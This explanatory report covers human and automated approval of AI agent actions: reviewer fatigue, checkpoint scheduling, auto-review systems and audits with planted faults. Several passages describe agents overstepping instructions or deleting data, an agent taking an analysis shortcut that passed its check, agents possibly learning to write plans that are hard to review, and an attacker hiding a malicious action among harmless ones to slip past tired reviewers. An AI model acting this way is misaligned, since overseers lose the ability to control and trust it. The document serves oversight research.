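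People already ration their attention. The practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed watched agents more or less closely depending on the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the tool and the time they had. Some people let the agent run everything without asking. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of file damage, and in 105 of them the way users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to the problem. Eighty of those 105 involved users who had let the agent run this way, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effects. Some reports fall into both groups.

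### What one prompt is worth

The value of a prompt is the harm it can be expected to prevent. If a share *p* of commands is harmful, each harmful command costs *L* and the approver catches a share *c* of them, a prompt is worth

*p* × *L* × *c*.

Suppose one command in 1,000 does $5,000 of harm, and a developer who costs $60 an hour spends 20 seconds on each prompt, or $0.33 of their time. These figures are invented, but the catch rates below come from Anthropic's testers. Early in a session, the testers' catch rate was 17 per cent, so each prompt would prevent an average of $0.85 of harm. After 50 or more prompts, the rate was 5 per cent and the average would fall to $0.25, which is less than the prompt costs. A prompt breaks even at a catch rate of 6.6 per cent.

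Later commands are just as dangerous as early ones, so a company should first drop the prompts for the safest commands, wherever they come in the session. Suppose a session has 50 equally risky prompts, and the prompts themselves cause the decline. Dropping any one of them moves every later prompt up a place, so the company loses only the value of the fiftieth prompt, about $0.25, and saves $0.33. Choosing the right commands matters far more than asking early. If software could pick out a group of commands in which one in 50 is harmful, each prompt would be worth $17 at the higher catch rate and $5 at the lower one.

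If something other than the prompts caused the testers' decline, asking less often won't help. The calculation also leaves out false alarms. If the developer wrongly rejects 3 per cent of sound commands and each mistake wastes five minutes, a prompt costs another $0.15.

A person adds very little by reviewing everything that a good automated check has already allowed. In Anthropic's experiment, testers rejected only six of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the check would have let through. With the same invented costs, asking a person about every command the check allows would prevent about $0.03 of harm per command. A company that could lose $500,000 from each harmful command might still find that worthwhile, but it would do better to find a reviewer who catches more.

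### Stakes, reversibility and the ability to judge

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and having people review actions that are high-impact, irreversible, unfamiliar or directed outside the organisation. In the formula above, *L* is higher when the stakes are high and lower when the damage is easy to undo.

The approver's ability to tell good requests from bad ones determines *c*. Without it, asking for approval doesn't help, however important the decision is. A sales manager who can't read code will reject harmful and harmless commands about equally often, even if he is alert. The company should send those commands to an engineer or show the manager what they would do. The manager may still be the best person to ask whether former customers would mind losing their history, which the engineer can't work out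 from the database.

Agents can also find some answers themselves. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several tasks that share one person's attention. If an agent searches for missing information, it uses its own time and leaves the person free to help with other tasks. It can also keep working while it waits for an answer. In the account clean-up, the agent should look up which accounts belong to paying customers before asking anyone whether to delete them.

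*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also proposes a maximum workload for each reviewer and level of risk. When requests exceed it, the company has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Without such a limit, the reviewer usually has to speed up. Counting requests is a poor way to measure workload, because one plan may take more effort to review than ten yes-or-no prompts. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) therefore limits how much of a person's attention agents can use for each task, and measures the burden of their questions as well as the number.

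### When to stop a long task for a check

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied where to place checks in tasks with many steps. They first watched eight people use agents for jobs such as booking travel and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. Most people dealt with errors in the same way:

1. **Confirm:** compare the result with what they wanted.
2. **Diagnose:** go through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake.
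3. **Correct:** tell the agent how to fix it.
4. **Redo:** wait while the agent repeats that step and everything after it.

Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. Checking every step was no better, and one said they would rather do the task themselves.

The researchers turned this sequence into a scheduling problem. Each step has some probability of success, and an error makes everything after it wrong. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, a ten-step task comes out right only about 35 per cent of the time. Let *B*(*j*) be the shortest expected time to finish once the user has verified everything up to step *j*. If the user last checked after step *i* and will next check after step *j*, the expected time is

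confirm + *P*(no error) × *B*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first error at *m*) × [diagnose + correct + redo + *B*(*m* − 1)],

where the sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. The software starts at the end of the task and works backwards, finding the best next check from each point.

Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 2 of an eight-step shopping task, and each step takes 20 seconds. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. If the user also checks after step 4, the agent has to redo only three, which takes 60 seconds. But the user has to make that extra check even when nothing is wrong.

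Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people, using a simulated agent with errors copied from real ones. Each participant did shopping, image-editing and video-game tasks both with scheduled checks and with a single check at the end. The schedule cut the average time by 13.5 per cent, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred it. It saved about 29 per cent of the time when the error came early and 2 per cent when it came in the middle. When the error came late, the task took 4.5 per cent longer.

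This is good evidence that a few extra checks can save time, but not that they save attention. Waiting for the agent took 78 per cent of the total time, and people spent more time confirming results with the schedule than without it, although each confirmation was 38 per cent shorter because it covered fewer steps. People also wanted fewer checks for tasks that seemed simple, such as filling a shopping cart, even though the agent often failed at them.

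In the model, users recognise every error when they check, checking doesn't tire them, and the only harm from an error is lost time. These assumptions are unsafe for the account clean-up, because a check after step 3 would come after the deletion and the manager might not notice the problem anyway. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could include compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

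### Reviewers who get tired

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who does get tired. An automated guard gave 125 agent actions a risk score and sent those above a threshold to the reviewer. The simulated reviewer caught everything dangerous until reaching a capacity *C*, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. After ℓ requests, the reliability was

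*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)).

The table shows the result for three capacities.

| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything was always worse than reviewing a selection, because reviewers spent attention on harmless requests that they needed for dangerous ones. An attacker could exploit this by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. When the guard sent 88 per cent of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, an attack hidden among 50 harmless actions had a 40 per cent chance of success. When the guard sent 26 per cent, the attack didn't start to work until there were about 100 harmless actions.

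No real reviewer took part, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue. The numbers are probably also too optimistic, because even when exhausted, the simulated reviewer caught 20 per cent of dangerous actions, more than Anthropic's testers caught early in their sessions. The simulation shows that more review can make a system less safe, but a company would have to measure its own reviewers to find out when that happens.

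Results from real people suggest that cutting the number of requests is not enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, a second relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

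The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 per person. But people who set rules blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions. Their share was 20 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve each action (95 per cent interval 8 to 32), and 14.5 points lower than the automated reviewer's. People who set rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133.

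Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't refute the fatigue model. The three designs also differed in several ways, so Yan can't say which difference mattered. Still, the company can't assume that if it sends people fewer requests, they will examine the remaining ones more closely.

### What the platforms offer

Current products offer four main arrangements, which a company can combine.

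| Arrangement | What reaches the approver | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | One request before the work starts | Decisions about goals and scope | The plan may leave things out, or the agent may depart from it |
| Prompts for each action | Most commands, edits and network requests | A few actions with serious consequences | The approver sees too many, with too little context |
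| Batch review | A group of related changes | Changes that are easy to undo | A bad item can hide among good ones |
| Automated check | What the check blocks, if the agent can't find another way | Long, routine work | The approver never sees what the check misses |

Batch review works best before the agent does anything permanent. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, one setting in Claude Code lets the agent edit files freely so the user can review the changes together afterwards. In that mode, the agent can also delete files in the working folder without asking, and the user may not be able to recover them when reviewing later.

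Batches can still be better than prompts for each action, as in the account clean-up. If the agent deletes accounts 20 at a time, the reviewer would get 60 nearly identical prompts, with the 40 paying customers scattered among them. A single list with recently connected accounts at the top would show all 40 together.

Automated checks reduce the number of requests the most. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such check, used in OpenAI's Codex. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without permission. A second agent reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. The main agent found a safer alternative for four of these and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Manual approval would have sent the user all 720 requests.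 With only three, a person has time to spend several minutes on each.

The second agent makes mistakes too, catching 90.3 per cent of invented cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it can't guarantee security and doesn't review harmful actions inside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises companies with too many requests to change the sandbox's limits first, for example by allowing one specific command that runs a project's tests.

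Claude Code's check hands over to the user after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A company can also set rules that require Claude Code to ask the user before running particular commands, even when the check is on. For example, the company could leave routine work to the check and still have a person asked before any deletion from the live database.

Users still need to give informed approval at the start when there is an automated check, because the check treats their earlier instructions as evidence of consent. Anthropic found that in most of the missed cases it examined, its check detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In the account clean-up, the manager approved a plan that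 explicitly included deleting 1,200 accounts. The check might reasonably accept that as permission, even though she didn't know about the forty customers.

The following arrangement would put only two decisions in the clean-up to people.

| Step | Can the company undo it? | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| List the accounts | Nothing changes | Nobody |
| Export them | Yes, by repeating it | Software compares the file with the list and stops if an account is missing |
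| Delete them | Only for seven days | The manager, with advice from sales and the database engineer, before the plan starts |
| Email the owners | No | Someone who knows the customers reads the text and a few sample messages |
| Report the savings | Yes | The manager reads the report afterwards |

If the list of accounts changes after approval, the software asks the manager again. Otherwise, the deletion goes ahead without another prompt.

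### Whether to replace human approval

Anthropic argues that an automated check is safer than the way people typically click through prompts. Besides the experiment with testers, it cites sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and people who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. A model also judged how serious the harm was.

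In an earlier article, Anthropic reported that the check missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9 and 30 per cent. Anthropic also conceded in the article that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

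That advice assumes that a capable reviewer will be available. Mitchell and colleagues warn that relying on agents erodes the skills such a reviewer needs. They draw on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "irony of automation" in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. For example, an engineer who hasn't deleted an account by hand for two years may receive only the one request that the automated check couldn't settle.

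They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, agents may learn to write confident, simplified plans that are even harder to review critically.

Mitchell and colleagues therefore want companies to design the work around the overseer. Their proposals include regular practice without AI, breaks, rotation between tasks, and approvers who don't benefit from saying yes. Planted faults could show when someone needs a rest or more training, although one missed fault is weak evidence about an individual. To avoid an endless stream of prompts, they support batch review, limits on what agents may do without approval, and automated checks for anything that doesn't require human judgment.

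The evidence for skill decay is suggestive, and comes partly from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and partly from developers' own accounts. It doesn't show how quickly people who approve agent plans lose their skills, or how much practice would prevent it. But practice may not need to help much to be worthwhile. An hour of practice a week costs about $3,000 a year for a developer paid $60 an hour. If the company faces one $50,000 fault a year, practice that raises the chance of catching it by 20 percentage points saves an average of $10,000 a year.

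Both positions could be wrong. Anthropic compared its check with people who saw a long series of prompts in a test environment. If people who received ten well-chosen requests a day on their own projects caught more faults than the check, without blocking much more sound work, the check would have outperformed only a poor form of human review. A trial that randomly assigned teams to auto mode or redesigned human review could also provide evidence against Anthropic's position, if the teams in auto mode suffered more serious harm.

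Mitchell and colleagues' argument would be weaker if engineers who had overseen agents for a year did as well as similar engineers who hadn't, both at doing the work unaided and at catching planted faults. Companies would have less reason to pay for practice and rotation as a safety measure if these preserved people's skills but an automated check with occasional human review let through no more harm. A trial of whether overseeing agents erodes skill, or whether practice and rotation preserve it, would have to last many months, because a single session can reveal fatigue but not the gradual loss of an ability.

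## Combining the measures into a standard for sign-off

A company that leaves its riskiest decisions to people may have to convince a regulator, an insurer or its own board that those people know what they are approving. Showing that an approve button exists is not enough, so an audit can combine comprehension questions, planted faults and written reasons as evidence. Zhu and Cai argue that a test of oversight should measure how well people detect problems and intervene, how much time and mental effort this takes, and whether the system recovers.

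### An audit protocol

The auditor should be someone who doesn't manage the approvers and has no stake in the agent's success. The work has six steps:

1. **Sort plans by risk.** High-risk plans include those that nobody can undo and those that affect people outside the company. The auditor draws plans at random within each class, because a team that picks its own plans will tend to pick tidy ones.
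2. **Build the answer keys** before the plans reach the approvers, using templates and dry runs.
3. **Ask two or three questions after some approvals**, without announcing which.
4. **Plant faults at a disclosed rate.** Approvers know roughly how many requests are tests but not which ones. Anyone who reads the results also needs the rate, because people miss more faults when faults are rare.
5. **Ask for reasons** after every rejection and after a random sample of approvals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends documented reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, and checks on a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. If approvers had to justify every approval, many would probably paste in a stock phrase.
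6. **Report the results by risk class and session length**, with false alarms next to catches.

Where a plan involves a choice between acceptable options, the auditor can add the coin-flip test of deference.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests two further checks. The first is to replay past near misses to approvers under their normal workload and compare their decisions with those of reviewers who have enough time and resources to establish the right answer. The second is to ask approvers to reconstruct a finished task, including the points where someone could have intervened.

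### An invented audit

Suppose 20 approvers at a software company review about 4,000 plans in three months. The auditor tells everyone that about one plan in 50 will be a test, then plants 80 faults, four per approver. The auditor also checks 400 real plans and finds them all sound. People approve 376 of these, and the auditor asks questions after 100 of those approvals. "Early" in the table means among an approver's first ten requests of the day, including permission prompts.

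| Plans | Planted faults rejected | Rejected for the right reason | Sound plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, early | 16 of 20 | 13 | 7 of 100 |
| High risk, later | 10 of 20 | 7 | 6 of 100 |
| Lower risk, early | 15 of 20 | 12 | 6 of 100 |
| Lower risk, later | 11 of 20 | 8 | 5 of 100 |
| All | 52 of 80 (65%) | 40 (50%) | 24 of 400 (6%) |

The 95 per cent interval for the catch rate runs from roughly 54 to 75 per cent. Sensitivity, the measure of how well people tell faulty plans from sound ones, is

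*d*′ = *z*(0.65) − *z*(0.06) ≈ 0.39 + 1.55 ≈ 1.9.

Approvers answered all the key questions correctly after 58 of the 100 approvals.

Approvers rejected 12 faulty plans without giving the right reason. They reject 6 per cent of sound plans, so we would expect them to reject about five of the 80 faulty ones for reasons unrelated to the fault. Some of the other seven rejections may have come from people who sensed that something was wrong but couldn't say what, and others from people who noticed that the planted text looked artificial. The auditor should check for the latter.

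The 58 per cent comes from sound plans, so approving them was always the right decision. But in 42 of those approvals, the approver had missed at least one fact they needed to know for the approval to count, such as when a deletion becomes permanent. These approvers made the right decision because the agent's plan was sound, and they would have had little protection if it hadn't been.

The 58 per cent figure comes from different plans from the 50 per cent of faults that people correctly identified, and the difference between the two is small enough to be chance. Comparing them therefore does not show that approvers know more when asked than they use unprompted.

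Session length matters more. Approvers caught 31 of 40 faults early in the day and 21 of 40 later. They rejected about as many sound plans at both times, so *d*′ fell from 2.3 to 1.7. They had become worse at telling sound plans from faulty ones, not just less willing to reject plans. Approvers caught 26 of 40 faults in each risk class, so unless the high-risk faults were harder to spot, they took no more care over plans that could do lasting damage.

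The overall figure also depends on how the auditor spread the faults over the day. If three-quarters of the company's plans come up later in the day, the catch rate for ordinary work would be about 59 per cent instead of 65. The true rate is probably lower still, because real faults are much rarer than one in 50.

### Repeated results from one person

The interval of 54 to 75 per cent is valid only if the 80 results are independent, but each approver supplied four of them, and a careful person will tend to catch more faults than a careless one. In the extreme case, where everyone catches either all four faults or none, each person's last three tests add no information, and the auditor effectively has only 20 results.

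The usual correction divides the number of results by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of results per person and ρ measures how alike one person's results are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different people, and 1 if they are identical. With ρ at 0.2, the 80 results are worth 80 / 1.6 = 50, and the interval widens to between 51 and 77 per cent. With ρ at 1, it runs from 43 to 82 per cent.

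The effective sample size shrinks even more for the 400 sound plans, because each approver judged 20 of them. With ρ at 0.2, they provide about as much information as 83 independent results, and the false alarm rate could be anywhere from 3 to 13 per cent. Testing more people therefore improves the estimate more than testing the same people again.

The same problem arises if the 80 planted faults are copies of only eight, because the audit then mostly measures how approvers handle those eight.

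### What the company can say about one approver

A claim about an individual needs far more tests than four. To support a catch rate of at least 90 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, an approver has to face 29 planted faults and miss none. Someone whose true rate is exactly 90 per cent would do this with a probability of

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047,

which is just under 5 per cent. With 28 faults, the probability is slightly over 5 per cent. If the approver misses one fault, the requirement rises to 46.

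If one plan in 50 contains a planted fault, an approver has to review 1,450 plans to encounter 29 faults. An approver who reviews 200 plans a quarter would need nearly two years, during which their skill and the agent would both change. The test also fails many good approvers. Someone who catches 98 per cent of faults has a 44 per cent chance of missing at least one of the 29.

Four faults per approver are too few even to rank the approvers. If all 20 had the same catch rate of 65 per cent, three or four of them would get a perfect score by luck, and a company would gain nothing by putting those people in charge of high-risk plans.

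### Setting a pass mark

The catch rate a company needs depends on how many failures it can survive. If *N* seriously faulty plans reach approvers each year and the company can tolerate *T* of them going ahead, the catch rate must be at least

1 − *T*/*N*.

Suppose the invented company expects 20 such plans a year, judging from past incidents, and could cope with missing two. It needs to catch 90 per cent of them. If it caught only 65 per cent, seven would get through.

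A pass mark for catching flawed plans also needs a limit on false alarms. If approvers reached a 90 per cent catch rate just by rejecting more plans, with *d*′ still at 1.9, they would reject about a quarter of all sound plans, and their colleagues would soon look for ways to avoid their review.

The pass mark should apply to the bottom of the interval. Otherwise a company could plant ten faults, catch nine and pass, even though its true catch rate might be only 60 per cent. The company should set its pass marks before seeing the results. It should not average comprehension and catches into a single score, because a good result on one could hide a bad result on the other.

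### What a failed audit should trigger

The invented company's lower limit is 54 per cent, which falls well short of the standard. It should first reduce the harm that a missed fault can do. It could stop accepting high-risk approvals after an approver's tenth request of the day, and suspend accounts before deleting them. It should also recheck recent high-risk approvals while it can still reverse them, which for deletions means within seven days.

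Only then should it look for the cause. The pattern of results offers some clues.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers but few catches | Approvers can work out consequences when asked but don't look for them | Ask for a prediction before approval |
| Many catches but wrong answers | They recognise familiar faults without following the plan | Plant unfamiliar faults and see whether the catch rate holds |
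| Many rejections but few correct reasons | They are cautious in general, or the planted text looks odd | Make the faults more realistic |
| Good results early but not later | They get too many requests | Set a daily limit |
| Poor results even with plenty of time | They lack facts or expertise | Show the dry run, or choose other approvers |

After making a change, the company needs a new audit with new faults. If approvers still fail, it should stop using the agent for that kind of plan, or find a technical control that doesn't depend on the approvers.

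### What an approval record should keep

A dispute usually concerns one approval, which an audit may not have sampled. The record of each approval should therefore let an outsider reconstruct what the approver saw, knew and could have done. Here is an invented record for the original account clean-up.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version shown | Five-step plan, first draft, with no dry-run results |
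| System | Exact versions of the model and the agent software |
| Who decided | The manager in person, with no saved rule or other agent |
| Time | Open for 50 seconds; her 31st request of the day |
| Question and answer | "Who will notice when step 3 has run?" "Nobody" |
| Reason | "Saves storage costs" |
| Choices offered | Approve or reject |

The version matters because an agent may revise its plan several times, and the approver may have seen only an early draft. The system entry follows Zhu and Cai, who want evaluations to identify the exact model and describe the software around it, since changing either can alter what an agent does.

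This record shows that the manager misunderstood the plan, and that the company gave her no dry run, sent her 30 other requests first and offered her no way to suspend the accounts instead of deleting them. If the agent then deleted the accounts, the company would have to explain why it acted on her approval after recording her wrong answer. Some companies may therefore prefer not to ask the question.

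### Teaching to the test and watching the staff

A company can raise its score without improving anything. Suppose its approvers catch 95 per cent of obvious faults and 20 per cent of subtle ones. If 60 of 80 planted faults are obvious, the overall catch rate is 76 per cent. If only 20 are obvious, the same approvers catch 39 per cent. The auditor should therefore choose the faults, keep them secret from whoever trains the approvers, and report a separate catch rate for each kind. The company could also schedule the audit for a quiet month or label risky plans as low-risk, so the auditor should choose the dates and check the labels.

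The records also contain employees' mistakes, reasons and working speed, minute by minute. If managers use them to rate people, approvers will protect themselves by rejecting more plans, copying questions into another AI system or writing reasons that sound good. The company can limit this by showing approvers their own results and managers only the group's, and by having someone outside the management line unlock individual answers after an incident. It should delete the answers once nobody is likely to dispute the plan's effects.

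Other performance targets can undermine a sign-off standard. An approver whose bonus depends on plans per hour, for example, loses money by stopping to check one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* advises that throughput measures should not harm the careers of people who override a system.

### Blame without authority

An approval standard can also shift blame to the person who approved the plan. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) warn that users of agents risk becoming "moral crumple zones". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term for people who take the blame for a system's failure though they had little control over it, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

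Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know what the agent can and can't do, can observe its actions and can control them. Companies often provide a way to intervene, such as a pause button, but neglect the rest. In one test they describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read.

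Their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows how hard a fault can be to detect. Scientists testing agents asked one to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the result passed the automatic check, and the scientists found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. Approving the result on the basis of that check would have been an understandable mistake.

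The laboratory cases are good evidence that such faults are hard to see. But they involve scientists evaluating agents rather than employees blamed for an agent's faults, so they don't show how often the wrong person is blamed.

Passi and Singh want the companies that deploy agents to give overseers time, training and staff, and to name who can halt an agent, revoke its passwords or demand that it repeat the work. They also want contracts to guarantee access to the relevant logs and an independent assessment, so that an investigation doesn't depend on the vendor's goodwill.

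The AI Act may also encourage misplaced blame, because it treats automation bias partly as something overseers should be aware of. A manager who is aware of the bias still has only seconds to review her 31st request. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, find that the Act's focus on the providers of AI systems does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

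A fair rule would hold an approver responsible only if the record shows that they had the relevant facts, enough time, the authority to refuse and a workable alternative. Someone who had all four and approved a deletion without reading the plan has no good excuse. If any were missing, the investigation should start with whoever designed the approval step. If the agent had already done something permanent before asking for approval, Zhu and Cai would call the request a notification, since the person no longer controlled anything.

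### When a certificate replaces safety

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) raises a more basic objection. Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. As a result, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look legitimate without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Such policies remain popular, and *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the emerging default safeguard for AI in American government.

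Ben Green proposes that an agency must justify using an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the proposal. An audit with planted faults can provide some of that evidence, ideally during a trial before the agent goes live.

An audit score can't justify the plan or the agent's powers. An approver could catch every faulty deletion without settling whether the company should delete former customers' data, or why the agent needs the power to delete active accounts. A private company has no equivalent of a public vote, but its board could decide these questions separately, before anyone sees an audit score.

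Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also worry about symbolic oversight but are more hopeful that good design can prevent it. They call oversight effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they divide the work into three layers. One person checks individual outputs as they appear, others look for patterns over weeks and retrain or redesign the system, and compliance staff enforce the rules. In the clean-up, the second group might notice that agents keep assuming something is unused because nobody logs in to it, and correct this for all future plans.

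Gaube and colleagues also offer a template for documenting who does what, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they used it to find that two official overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. This is evidence that writing down duties exposes gaps, but not that the template prevents harm. They concede that testing whether oversight meets legal requirements is hard, because the criteria are difficult to turn into measurements.

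Another reply to Green is that many organisations already use agents, and catching 65 per cent of faults is better than catching none. That holds only if the approvals don't encourage the company to take more risks. Without approvers, all 20 of the invented company's faulty plans would go ahead each year. With approvers who catch 65 per cent, seven would. But if the board sees a certificate and lets agents carry out three times as many high-risk plans, approvers will receive 60 faulty ones and miss 21, one more than the 20 that would have gone ahead originally without approvers.

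A certificate should state the agent version, the kinds of plan, the number of requests per approver and the total volume that the audit covered. It should lapse when any of these changes substantially, including when the company gives the agents more work because they passed the audit.
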